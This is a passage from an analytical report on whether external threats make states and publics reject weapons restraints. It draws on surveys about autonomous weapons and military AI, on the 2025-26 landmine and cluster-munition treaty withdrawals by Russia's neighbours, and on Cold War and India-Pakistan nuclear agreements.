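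Both sets of results would make sense if threatened states were willing to endorse limits on everyone but hesitated to bind themselves first. Nobody has shown this directly. A good test would be to track a state before and after its main rival joined a treaty and see whether the rival's decision changed its own.

### Does a threat make people want autonomous weapons?

International humanitarian law refers to the "dictates of public conscience", and campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons cite polls as evidence of what that conscience is. *Algorithmic Aversion?* describes polls in which about 55% of American adults and 61% of people across several countries opposed these weapons. The polls usually gave no context, so they could not show whether people would feel the same with an enemy in mind.

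The political scientist Michael Horowitz tested this in an early experiment with Americans. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), he reported that support for the weapons rose when he presented them as more necessary, which he defined in several ways. This result made it harder to treat the polls as proof of a fixed moral objection. But a weapon can seem necessary because it works better than the alternatives, even if the enemy is no more dangerous.

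DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) surveyed 2,500 Americans for *AI on the Battlefield?* and found that people who saw more competition from other countries were also more supportive of lethal AI weapons. Supporters of the weapons may simply be more inclined to see rivals, so the researchers also ran an experiment in which they told some respondents that other countries were already developing such weapons. This increased support.

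Support for the weapons rose whether the other countries were rivals or allies. Fear of attack cannot easily explain the effect of allies, since few Americans expect an ally to attack them. People may instead dislike falling behind, or may take an ally's programme as a sign that the weapons are acceptable. The experiment shows that other countries' behaviour affects opinion, but threat probably explains only part of that effect.

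In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They told some people that the opponent was a terrorist group and others that it was an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, the type of opponent had no significant general effect on support for autonomous weapons. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target did affect support, with similar effects in all four countries. Support was higher in China than in the other three.

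The experiment showed that the type of enemy did not matter, but it could not show whether having an enemy matters, because both versions of the story included one.

Errors also affected support in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, in which 999 Americans read about a UN-backed operation against insurgents where a commander could send either a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. Most were initially averse to the autonomous drone, but support shifted quickly towards it when they learned that it was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target. Part of the public's resistance is therefore fear of the technology, and that fear may fade if the technology improves, whatever happens to the threat.

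### Attitudes in nine countries

The broadest recent evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which reports a January 2026 survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents rated six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

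Only about 5% of the variation in support for restraints on AI was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. If closeness to a threat had a large effect on public opinion, we would expect bigger differences between countries, because Finland borders Russia and China claims Taiwan, while Spain has no comparable neighbour. Support was relatively high in Taiwan, but it was also high in China, the country Taiwan has most reason to fear.

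Personal attitudes explained more. The figures below show how much support for military AI changed with each one-point rise in an attitude, which was also measured on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Attitude | Change in support |
|---|---|
| Belief that AI benefits society | +0.45 |
| Hawkishness (acceptance of military force) | +0.17 |
| Worry about the risks of AI | +0.10 |
| Confidence in international rules and institutions | +0.10 |
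| Moral objection to machines that kill without human control | −0.01 |

A person at the top of the hawkishness scale would therefore support military AI about one point more than an otherwise similar person at the bottom. But people can be hawkish without feeling threatened, since someone can believe in a strong army while living in a safe country.

Jungherr and colleagues expected people who worried about AI to oppose its military use, but found that they were slightly more supportive of it. The worries included job losses, loss of control over people's lives and a threat to humanity's existence. People who think AI is powerful and dangerous may not want to leave it to an enemy. Alternatively, people who pay more attention to AI may see both its risks and its uses. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers questioned each person only once and did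 not vary what people knew about other countries' programmes.

Support for military AI was higher among people who had confidence in international rules. The researchers had expected more support from people who thought the rules were failing, so this result also counts against a simple link between insecurity and arming.

Finns who distrusted Russia more were slightly more supportive of military AI. Support rose by about 0.05 points for each point of distrust, so the least and most trusting Finns differed by only 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and the confidence interval barely excluded zero. The association was the same size in Spain and Italy, so distance from Russia made no visible difference. In Taiwan, distrust of China had no clear association with support. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and with three powers and nine countries, one or two such associations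 could appear by chance.

No country in the survey was fighting a war on its own territory. The survey left out Ukraine, Israel, South Korea and Russia, so it may have missed the publics for whom an external threat matters most. Of the uses it asked about, the fully autonomous weapon had the least support in every country, even though the question described it as a defence system. Average support for it fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom.

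### Wanting a weapon and accepting a limit

Most of these surveys asked whether people would approve of a weapon, not whether they would accept an agreement to limit it. This matters because someone who wants their country to keep up with a rival may also want both countries to stop. In the American survey by DiGiuseppe and colleagues, competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield, even though news of other countries' programmes increased support for the weapons.

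Governments can also support restraint while building up their forces. Risse pointed out that South Korea has supported arms control to reduce the threat from North Korea while modernising its own forces. He argued that researchers were wrong to treat a military build-up as proof that a state opposes restraint. A state may even arm to push its rival into an agreement.

It is easy to support global cooperation in a survey, just as it is to vote yes in the UN General Assembly. A harder test would be to ask people whether they would still accept a limit if inspectors had to visit their country's bases, or if there were a one-in-three chance that a rival was cheating.

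## What did states near Russia do about the landmine and cluster munition bans?

Six NATO members have a land border with Russia. All six joined the Ottawa Convention, and all but Norway left it between December 2025 and February 2026. Their decisions can show how governments that have accepted a restraint treat it after a threat grows. Risse's voting data could not show this because they end before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

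The table also includes Ukraine, which is fighting Russia. Most of the joining dates come from the Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Mine Convention Withdrawals* (2025), in which Sean Watts, a law professor at the US Military Academy, defended the states that were leaving. The date of the Baltic exits comes from Donmez's *Global Mine Ban Treaty Meeting Ends with Withdrawals by Five States* (2025), and the date of Poland's exit comes from Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

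| State | Joined the landmine ban | Position in December 2026 | Cluster munitions ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | July 1998 | Party | Party |
| Lithuania | May 2003 | Left 27 December 2025 | Left 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia | May 2004 | Left 27 December 2025 | Never joined |
| Latvia | July 2005 | Left 27 December 2025 | Never joined |
| Ukraine | December 2005 | Still bound, but says it has suspended the treaty | Never joined |
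| Finland | January 2012 | Left 10 January 2026 | Never joined |
| Poland | December 2012 | Left 20 February 2026 | Never joined |

### Why they joined a ban that Russia had refused

Russia was outside the convention both when these governments joined and when they left. Rival coverage (q) was therefore zero both times, so Russia's absence cannot by itself explain why they changed their minds. The burden of inspection (s) is low because the convention relies mostly on members' own reports. With q at zero and s close to zero, the acceptance condition simplifies to h > tc, so the peacetime benefits (h) must exceed the chance of war (t) times the loss from having no mines (c). If a state joins and later leaves, at least one of h, t and c has changed, or its government believes it has.

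Watts wrote that none of the Baltic states, nor Poland, seemed to face a serious or imminent land invasion when they joined the landmine convention, and all four were in NATO or about to enter it. He thought many parties to the convention had either faced no such danger or belonged to an alliance in which other members could still use mines.

Finland is harder to explain. When it gave up landmines in 2012, it had the longest border with Russia and was not in NATO, and most people concerned with its defence believed that the army's plans depended on mines. Majamaa (2017), in *A Small Sacrifice for Security*, concluded that Finnish leaders saw security more broadly and counted a strong, cohesive international community among the country's vital interests. On this account, h was large enough to outweigh a real military loss. Finland's decision is hard to reconcile with the claim that closeness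 to a threat rules out restraint.

### The reasons they gave for leaving

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended withdrawing from the landmine ban. According to Watts, they cited worsening security on a "vulnerable Eastern Flank" and wanted "flexibility and freedom of choice" in weapons. They also expected withdrawal to send a "clear message" that they were ready to defend their territory.

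Finland followed on 1 April. The Barents Observer's *Finland leaves Ottawa mine ban treaty, citing geopolitical security concerns* quotes Prime Minister Petteri Orpo as saying that the country "is not currently facing an immediate military threat". He argued that leaving would give Finland more ways to prepare for changes in its surroundings. In October 2026, shortly before a decision to buy mines, he called Russia a long-term threat to Finland and Europe.

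The Finnish Defence Forces had concluded that mines would slow an attacker and reduce Finnish casualties in a war, and that conscripts could easily learn to use them. Defence Minister Antti Häkkänen said mines are a defensive weapon well suited to Finland's terrain. Parliament approved the exit by 157 votes to 18, according to Counter-IED Report's *Finland exits landmine ban treaty amid defence shift*, so the decision had support well beyond the governing parties.

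Most of these reasons concern c, the military value of the mines, but the "clear message" is meant to lower t by persuading Russia that it would suffer heavy losses if it attacked.

### Do anti-personnel mines help a defender?

The case for leaving the landmine ban depends heavily on mines being useful to a defending army. Watts argued that they are very useful, mainly for reasons other than killing. A minefield slows an infantry attack, which gives the defenders time to aim more weapons at the attackers and bring up more troops. It can also push the attackers towards ground the defenders have chosen. Watts pointed to Ukraine, where Russian and North Korean infantry look for thinly held stretches of the front and try to overrun them before the Ukrainians can concentrate their fire.

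The International Committee of the Red Cross, which campaigned for the ban, takes the opposite view. Its 1996 study and 2004 update found no evidence that anti-personnel mines are indispensable or of high military value. *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?*, by Garbino and Anctil Avoine of the Swedish Defence University, reaches a similar conclusion from more recent wars. Huge minefields failed to stop offensives in Iraq in 1991 and 2003 and in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 and 2023. Attackers can clear a path or go around, and sometimes they capture the mines and use them against the defenders, as the Allies did in 1942 with the Devil's Gardens, an enormous German minefield in Egypt.

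Both camps agree that a minefield cannot stop an army on its own. Garbino and Anctil Avoine wrote that minefields work only when soldiers watch them and can fire on anyone who enters, and Watts noted that good military doctrine calls for this. Iraq's failure to hold its lines therefore shows little about how much a well-defended minefield would delay an army.

They also disagree about substitutes. The convention bans only mines that the victim sets off, so an army can still lay mines against vehicles and use charges that a soldier fires by wire. In 2024 Ukrainian legal reviews concluded that remotely controlled devices against infantry were lawful too. Someone has to be nearby to operate these weapons, or at least be watching, but Watts himself says someone should be watching a minefield anyway. This seems to be the critics' best point, because c is small if lawful weapons can cause most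 of the same delay.

However, the Red Cross studies long predate the war that changed these governments' minds. Garbino and Anctil Avoine replied that mines are only marginally effective even in the trench warfare in Ukraine, and that few states openly prepare for that kind of war. Comparing Ukrainian positions with and without anti-personnel mines would provide better evidence than either side's historical examples.

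Garbino and Anctil Avoine suspected that states left mainly to show that they would do "whatever it takes". The ministers' talk of a clear message gives this some support. Such a signal could be useful even if the mines were not, because a government prepared to mine its own land shows that it will accept harm to its own people. The most likely victims are civilians who live near a minefield.

### Why they left after 2022 and not after 2014

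Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014. Watts thought this should already have made clear how much the situation had changed for Russia's neighbours. None of them left the convention at the time, and Finland kept destroying its mines until 2015.

*Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* (*From expendable to indispensable?*), from Sweden's defence research agency (FOI), gives the most detailed explanation of what made the return of mines possible in Finland. The most important factor was a new assessment of Russian strategy and tactics, based on the war in Ukraine. Other factors included political changes in Finland and the United States and the state of Finland's population and economy.

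This fits the dates. Russia took Crimea with almost no fighting, so army planners could learn little from it about mines. In 2022 Russia first tried a fast armoured advance, and both armies dug in when it failed. Russian commanders then sent infantry forward in large numbers and accepted very heavy losses for small gains. For a planner in Helsinki or Vilnius, the war probably increased both t and c. The kind of attack that Russia was able and willing to make had changed, although the distance to Russia had not and Orpo denied that an attack was imminent.

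The withdrawals still took three years. The Finnish armed forces began their review only in the summer of 2024. That November, the defence ministry told AFP that the reasons were "lessons from the war in Ukraine, and the strained security situation". Estonia's prime minister said around the same time that his country was following Finland's lead. Governments seem to have watched one another, which makes sense if leaving a humanitarian treaty is less embarrassing once other states have left.

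The United States may also have made leaving easier. In November 2024, after decades of mostly keeping to the spirit of the landmine ban, it agreed to supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines. Stohl, of the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, argued that the European withdrawals could possibly be traced to this decision. In the acceptance condition, the decision would have reduced h, because a ban is worth more to its members when powerful states respect it. It may have sped up the withdrawals, but it did not start the process, because Finland's review was already under way and Lithuania's parliament had already voted to leave the cluster munitions ban.

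NATO membership did not prevent the exits either. Finland kept the landmine ban before joining NATO in 2023, then gave notice two years later that it would leave the ban, even though a security guarantee should make a restraint easier to accept. The political changes in Washington may help to explain this, if Finns had come to trust American protection less. It is also possible that the guarantee mattered less than what Finland had learned about Russian infantry.

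### Article 20 and Ukraine's "suspension"

Leaving the convention in peacetime is easy. Article 20 requires only six months' notice and an explanation. An early draft would have required the state to cite extraordinary events that had jeopardised its supreme interests, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Watts cited Stuart Casey-Maslen, who wrote in a legal commentary on the convention that a state's reasons need not be well founded.

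Before 2025, only one state had tried to leave the landmine ban. Eritrea announced its withdrawal in July 2023, after other parties found that it had failed to report on its mine clearance, but had reversed the decision by October.

Ukraine announced on 29 June 2025 that it would withdraw from the landmine convention, according to The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025). A withdrawal cannot take effect while the country is at war, and in July Ukraine instead told the other parties that it was suspending the convention's operation. Russia had used mines on a huge scale, and Ukraine's foreign ministry argued that this created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor".

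The other parties rejected Ukraine's suspension at their December 2025 meeting in Geneva, which Ukraine did not attend. In their final report, they affirmed that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation", as Abramson recounted, and called on Ukraine to engage further with them. They expressed only "regret" over the five states that were leaving lawfully. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak.

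So Article 20 allowed five states at peace to leave the treaty but not Ukraine, which Russia had invaded and which had the strongest reason to want mines. Watts saw withdrawals as the law of war working as intended, since states adjust their commitments as their security changes. Garbino and Anctil Avoine thought the promise was unconditional, because members undertake never to use mines "under any circumstances". Both views have some basis in the treaty's text.

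The clause may also have encouraged Ukraine's neighbours to leave early, since a government that waited for clear signs of an invasion could be at war before its six months were over. None of the five gave this as its main reason, but it would help explain Orpo's remark that there was no immediate threat.

The clause may not restrain Ukraine much in practice. In 2024 Ukraine said it was complying fully and that prosecutors were investigating alleged mine use by its soldiers. The American mines it later received are designed to stop working within two weeks, but Watts thought using them would probably still break the ban. Global Issues' *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025) reported signs of new Ukrainian use in 2024 and 2025, including mines apparently dropped by drones, though the extent was unclear.

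Ukraine also doesn't fit the idea that harm from a weapon makes a state want to ban it. By February 2026 mines and other explosives may have contaminated about 132,000 square kilometres of its territory, according to Global Rift. Lebanon, with far less contaminated land, joined the convention during a conflict. The difference may be that Lebanon's army, by its own account, had no mines to give up, while Ukraine's was trying to hold a long front against repeated infantry attacks.

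### What the five have done since leaving

Finland has moved fastest. Its armed forces began to buy mines and plan training soon after the exit took effect, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Finnish Defence Forces initiate anti-personnel landmine procurement and training*. Rabechault's *In Finland's forests, soldiers re-learn how to lay anti-personnel mines* (2026) reports that conscripts near Kajaani were setting tripwires by February 2026, and that an instructor said the army was still working out how best to use the mines.

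In October 2026, Finland's armed forces planned to buy a million antipersonnel mines for about 100 million euros and finish restocking by 2028, according to The Moscow Times' *Финляндия закупит миллион противопехотных мин* (2026), which cited the Finnish broadcaster Yle. Finland wants to produce the mines domestically, and Euromaidan Press' *Helsinki plans domestic landmine manufacturing* gave 2027 as the expected date for the first models.

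Finland destroyed about a million mines after it joined the landmine ban. Replacing them will cost around 100 euros per mine and take about two years from the date of exit, so the ban leaves Finland with expense and delay even after its membership ends. The delay also helps explain why a government might leave when it sees no immediate danger. If it waited until an attack looked likely, it would have no mines to lay even once it had the legal right to use them.

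Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines too, according to Abramson. Finnish officials have said they will not lay any in peacetime, and on 3 December 2026 Global Rift still described the states on NATO's eastern flank as only planning to lay mines. As long as the mines stay in storage, these countries get whatever deterrence the weapon provides with little danger to their civilians.

### Why Norway stayed

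Norway, which has about 200 kilometres of border with Russia in the far north, did not follow its neighbours in leaving the landmine ban. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, told Reuters reporter Fouche in April 2025 that he regretted Finland's decision to leave. He thought that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma attached to mines and make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use them. He was not worried about Norway's defence, because the country had bought advanced weapons that could attack from land, sea and air.

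Modern weapons partly explain Norway's position, but they do not clearly distinguish it from Finland. Finland is also modernising its army and plans to raise defence spending to at least 3% of GDP by 2029, yet it still wants a cheap, simple weapon that large numbers of conscripts can use.

NATO membership doesn't explain the difference either, since all six states are members and five of them left the landmine ban. Norway joined NATO in 1949, much earlier than the others, and may trust its allies more, but that is hard to check.

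Geography is a more promising explanation. Finland's border with Russia is about 1,340 kilometres long, nearly seven times the length of Norway's. Length alone isn't a sufficient explanation, though, because Poland's border with Russia is also only a little over 200 kilometres. The land behind the border probably matters more, because a weapon that delays infantry for a few hours is more useful to a country with little land to give up. Oslo is more than 1,000 kilometres from Russia, and the land between is mountainous and thinly populated. The Baltic states are small and flat, so even a short Russian advance could reach a major city. Poland and two of the Baltic states also border Belarus, Russia's ally.

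Norway also helped create the landmine ban. Negotiators agreed on the text in Oslo in September 1997, and ten years later Norway started the talks that led to the cluster munitions convention. Leaving would mean abandoning one of its best-known diplomatic achievements, which makes h larger for Norway than for a state that joined later. In a statement to the other parties, Norway (2025) acknowledged the security concerns of states that, like itself, border Russia. But it insisted that disarmament conventions are not only for peacetime, and it invited the departing states to rejoin one day.

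Sweden's case partly tests these explanations. Sweden was pressing for bans on mines and cluster munitions in the 1970s, and it too has remained in the convention. It reads the ban so strictly that Swedish soldiers may not plan or operate alongside Finland's new mines, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland’s mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026). This is a serious inconvenience for two allies whose armies work closely together. Sweden's choice suggests that a long commitment to a ban influences governments, but Sweden has no land border with Russia, so its commitment is tested less severely than Norway's.

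Geography and diplomatic history could both help explain why Norway stayed, and we cannot tell from one country how much each contributed. But since Norway stayed, a border with Russia is not enough to make a state leave.

### The American exception for Korea

The United States is far from any likely invader, but it refused to join the landmine ban because, it argued, mines were still needed to protect South Korea, an ally that is close to one. It would not support a treaty without exceptions for its security interests. Erickson's *Changing History?* describes how the organisers, who had moved the talks outside the UN's consensus system, rejected these exceptions because they did not want to weaken the text.

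People in this debate usually treat security guarantees as a way to help a weaker state accept a restraint. But here the United States' promise to defend South Korea gave the United States itself a reason to keep the weapon.

For many years the refusal made little practical difference. Abramson noted that the United States made no new mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none of the banned types until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. It was also the world's largest funder of mine clearance. In 2022 President Joe Biden restricted the use of these mines to the defence of South Korea, which brought American policy elsewhere close to the treaty.

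Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled the 2022 policy on 2 December 2025. His memo replaced the exception for South Korea's border with permission for American forces to deploy mines without geographic limits, and it let combatant commanders decide when and where to use the types that deactivate themselves. A new threat to South Korea cannot explain a policy that covers the whole world, so the change of president probably mattered more. The episode also shows that a restraint is weak when a government adopts it as its own policy, since a single memo was enough to remove this one.

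### Why most of Russia's neighbours never joined the cluster munitions ban

Norway and Lithuania were the only NATO members on Russia's border to join the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland accepted the landmine ban but never joined the cluster munitions convention. Growing fear of Russia cannot explain the difference, because Finland and Poland joined the landmine ban in 2012, four years after the cluster munitions convention opened for signature. Russia's own participation does not explain it either, because Russia joined neither treaty.

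The most likely reason is that they valued cluster munitions more than mines. During the landmine campaign, retired military leaders had argued that mines were unreliable and had little strategic value. Erickson wrote that campaigners found it harder to make this argument about cluster munitions, which the United States, Russia and others considered useful and were still using in wars. At least 77 countries had stocks of them and at least 34 had produced them. One cluster shell or rocket can hit troops and vehicles over a wide area, which is valuable to a small army that expects to fight a large one. Finland also had to consider what it would have left if it gave up both weapons within a few years.

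The same governments, facing the same enemy, made different choices about the two weapons, so what they stood to lose from each ban seems to have mattered more than the presence of a threat.

### How the terms helped allies of the United States to join

Negotiators wanted a complete ban, but they also needed states with modern armies to sign. They did this partly through the definition of the weapon. A munition falls outside the ban if it meets all of these conditions:

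- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each can detect and attack a single target;
- each has an electronic mechanism to destroy itself and an electronic feature to deactivate itself.

Weapons like these should leave far fewer unexploded bomblets behind. The definition let a technologically advanced state give up its older stocks and still develop a replacement. Erickson argued that this made it easier for sceptical governments to accept the treaty. This option was less useful to poorer states, which could not easily build or buy the newer weapons.

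The United States did not intend to join the cluster munition convention, and its allies feared that their soldiers would break the law if they fought beside American forces that used the weapon. Article 21 therefore allows members to take part in military operations with states outside the convention, even if those states may use cluster munitions. Members still may not use, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions themselves, or expressly ask for their use when the choice of munition is entirely their own. They must also encourage their partners to join and try to discourage them from using the weapon.

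Britain, France, Germany and Canada joined on these terms. The Ottawa Convention has no similar article, which is one reason Sweden now has trouble working with Finland. A drawback of the cluster munition article is that an ally of the United States can still benefit from a weapon it has renounced, and critics could fairly say this weakens the stigma.

### Lithuania's exit

Lithuania was the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. President Gitanas Nausėda argued that the treaty limited the country's defence and weakened deterrence, and parliament voted 103 to 1 to withdraw, according to Via Baltica's *Lithuania*. The government notified the UN in September 2024, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. Less than two weeks later, the Baltic states and Poland recommended leaving the landmine ban.

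According to Watts, defence officials said they wanted to deter an invasion, improve the country's defences quickly and work more easily with allies that had cluster munitions. They also said that the weapons had become more reliable and that other states had not joined the ban.

Article 21 evidently did not allow as much cooperation with allies as Lithuania wanted. It protects a soldier who fights beside Americans, but it does not let Lithuania store cluster shells for them or buy its own. That protection may be enough for an ally with large forces, but a country that might have to hold its border until help arrives has more reason to want the weapons on its soil beforehand.

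Lithuania already knew when it ratified the treaty that other states had not joined, so the complaint about their absence was not based on new information. But a state may accept a ban early in the hope that others will follow, and most of Lithuania's neighbours had now stayed out for more than a decade. By 2024 the treaty bound Lithuania but not Russia or the four other NATO members bordering Russia that had never signed.

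### The 2026 review conference in Laos

Members of the cluster munitions convention met in Vientiane, Laos, from 14 to 18 September 2026. Laos has supported the treaty since it was being drafted, mostly because of the harm these weapons have done there. American aircraft dropped around 270 million submunitions on the country between 1964 and 1973, and about 80 million of them did not explode, according to Xinhua's *Laos calls for shared humanitarian responsibility to heal wounds of war* (2026).

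Around the village of Phikyai in Laos, surveyors confirmed that 347 of the 423 hectares they examined were hazardous. Clearance teams have made about 120 hectares safe, nearly all of it farmland, and destroyed 3,461 explosive items. Cluster munitions are a daily danger in Laos, and the country faces no army today that it needs them to deter. Its support for the ban is good evidence that this danger creates demand for a ban, but weaker evidence of what Laos would do if it also feared an invasion.

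Other countries with contaminated land have reason to value these treaties because they bring help with clearance. The number of states with land contaminated by anti-personnel mines fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024, according to Global Rift, and Croatia declared its clearance complete in March 2026. As countries finish clearance, one of their main reasons for supporting the landmine ban becomes less pressing, though they may remember the harm from mines for a long time.

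Lithuania's departure was a central concern in Vientiane. In July, the Lao presidency circulated a draft declaration, the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026), which deeply regretted "the first-ever case" of a withdrawal and warned that it might set a precedent. The draft did not name Lithuania, and it acknowledged that the state had exercised its national sovereignty. It also reported that all 41 members that had to destroy stocks had finished, destroying nearly 1.5 million cluster munitions, and that 18 had completed their clearance, up from seven at the previous review conference.

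The convention has grown slowly, however. It had 112 parties by the time of the meeting, with only three new members since the last review, according to the draft. The conference produced a new five-year action plan, which CEOBS praised in *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026) for going further than earlier plans on environmental harm.

To prevent more withdrawals, the draft declaration promised "constructive engagement" with members and renewed efforts to persuade other countries to join. It also asserted that the humanitarian harm of cluster munitions outweighs any military value. A government that feared Russia would probably want to know how to defend itself if Russia keeps the weapon, which the draft did not explain.

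## When have threatened states accepted restraints?

The bans on landmines and cluster munitions applied to Russia's neighbours but not to Russia. Other threatened states have accepted restraints when their rival accepted the same limit, or when a stronger state offered protection or applied pressure. All the cases below involve nuclear weapons, whose dangers to their owners and neighbouring states are unusually obvious.

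### The hotline and the test ban of 1963

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, about 150 kilometres from Florida. The danger was close in distance, time and capability. President John F. Kennedy ended the crisis partly by secretly promising to remove American missiles from Turkey. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* (Arbatova, Perkovich and van Hooft, 2024) recommended such back channels because they let leaders compromise while protecting them from opponents at home.

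Within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had signed two agreements. The first, in June 1963, set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the crisis, messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive. The hotline reduced the risk that a misunderstanding would start a war, though it did not limit any weapons.

In August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, agreeing to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left underground tests legal, mainly because they could not agree on how to check a ban on them. Instruments abroad could detect an explosion in the air but could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would allow no more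 than three because he suspected the inspectors would be spies.

People also feared the tests themselves. An American test in 1954 had poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and scientists later found that children's teeth contained radioactive strontium from fallout. This harm reached the testing countries' own citizens, whoever their enemy was.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty has lasted more than sixty years, but it required little sacrifice. The United States and the Soviet Union did most of their nuclear testing underground after 1963. France and China, which were still developing their weapons, refused to join.

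### The missile limits of 1972

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. They also signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each country to two missile defence sites, and later lowered the limit to one.

At first, the American government did not want such a tight limit. President Richard Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, proposed a missile defense system called Safeguard with a dozen sites, and he expected American technology to outdo anything the Soviet Union could build. But in August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on the first phase, and the vice president broke the tie. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Laird and his deputy concluded that Congress would not pay for the full system soon, so they backed a strict treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to as few sites as Congress was willing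 to fund.

When it later seemed that Congress might fund four sites, the Defense Department asked for a four-to-one advantage. The Soviet negotiators insisted on equal numbers. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger concluded that the Soviets would accept nothing else, and settled for equal limits. Under the treaty, the United States gave up little that Congress would have paid for and still limited the Soviet Union.

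Satellites made the 1972 agreements possible without inspectors. They could photograph missile silos and the large radars that missile defences need, and each country promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide banned activity from them. Under the launcher freeze, however, satellites could be used to count silos but not the warheads on each missile, and both countries went on to fit several warheads to a single missile.

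A complete ban on missile defences would have been easier to check, because any test would have been a violation. But the Defense Department wanted to keep testing, so it accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating. Its officials also insisted on a clause that let either country withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Soviet negotiators and American supporters of a permanent limit thought the clause unnecessary, but it helped win over officials who hoped to build more defences one day. The United States used it in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had lasted thirty years.

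Later agreements had mixed results. Arbatova and colleagues wrote that the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 after Russia violated it, and that President Vladimir Putin suspended New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, in 2023. New START expired in February 2026.

The United States and the Soviet Union were still enemies, each able to destroy the other, when they made the agreements of 1963 and 1972. Gray could fairly reply that their relations were improving, but the Cuban crisis seems to have caused part of that improvement by showing both leaders how easily they could stumble into a nuclear war.

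### India and Pakistan's promise not to attack nuclear sites

In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, and Pakistan began to fear that India would attack Pakistani nuclear sites in the same way. Mehmood (2024) recounted in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* that Pakistan received intelligence reports of possible Indian strikes between 1982 and 1985. Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart at a 1983 meeting in Vienna that Pakistan would answer an attack by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. Such strikes could have spread radioactive material over large cities in both countries.

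In December 1985 the leaders of India and Pakistan publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and three rounds of talks turned the promise into a treaty. The United States encouraged the two countries. An American memorandum from 1986 expressed the hope that they would go on to agree not to make, test or transfer nuclear weapons.

The *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988) has only three articles. Neither country may take part in "any action aimed at" destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations. On 1 January each year, each must tell the other the latitude and longitude of its own installations. The agreement does not limit nuclear weapons or provide for inspections. Pakistan had wanted a clause on regular contacts between the two governments but dropped it because India feared that Pakistan would use it to introduce inspections.

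The main promise needs no inspectors, because a country would quickly notice an attack on one of its nuclear sites. It could then strike back in kind, which gives both countries a reason to keep the agreement.

The yearly lists also contain little that an attacker could use. Both governments keep them secret, but the lists from 1999 became public, and they gave positions only to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude. Mehmood calculated that this places a site within a circle with a radius of three to six kilometres. For some sensitive sites, the governments gave the coordinates of a nearby town.

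Mehmood also argued that each country may leave sites off its list, since the agreement does not explicitly require a complete list. This is a generous reading of an article that requires each country to report "its nuclear installations and facilities". But neither government has publicly accused the other of breaking the article, so the looser reading may suit them both.

Pakistan has refused to extend the promise. In 1994 and again in 1998, India proposed that the two countries also agree not to attack cities and economic targets with nuclear weapons. India's defence budget is about eleven times the size of Pakistan's, and Pakistan relies partly on threatening such targets to deter an invasion. In 1994, Pakistan asked India to pull back troops, aircraft and missiles as part of the deal, but India did not respond favourably. Pakistan faced the same enemy in both cases, but refused only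 the restraint that would have weakened its deterrent.

It is hard to tell whether the 1988 agreement has prevented any attacks. Toby Dalton argued that it is mainly symbolic and that nuclear deterrence now protects the sites. Mehmood replied that the legal ban obliges commanders to get political approval before striking them, and that the yearly exchange lets the governments reassure each other when other channels have closed. He found no verified attack up to 2024, which is consistent with both views.

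### The 2025 fighting and after

The agreement faced a severe test in May 2025, when India struck targets in Pakistan in Operation Sindoor. People on social media claimed that India had hit Kirana Hills, an area linked to Pakistan's nuclear programme, but an Indian air marshal denied it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported no radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan, according to The Week's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan IAEA* (2025).

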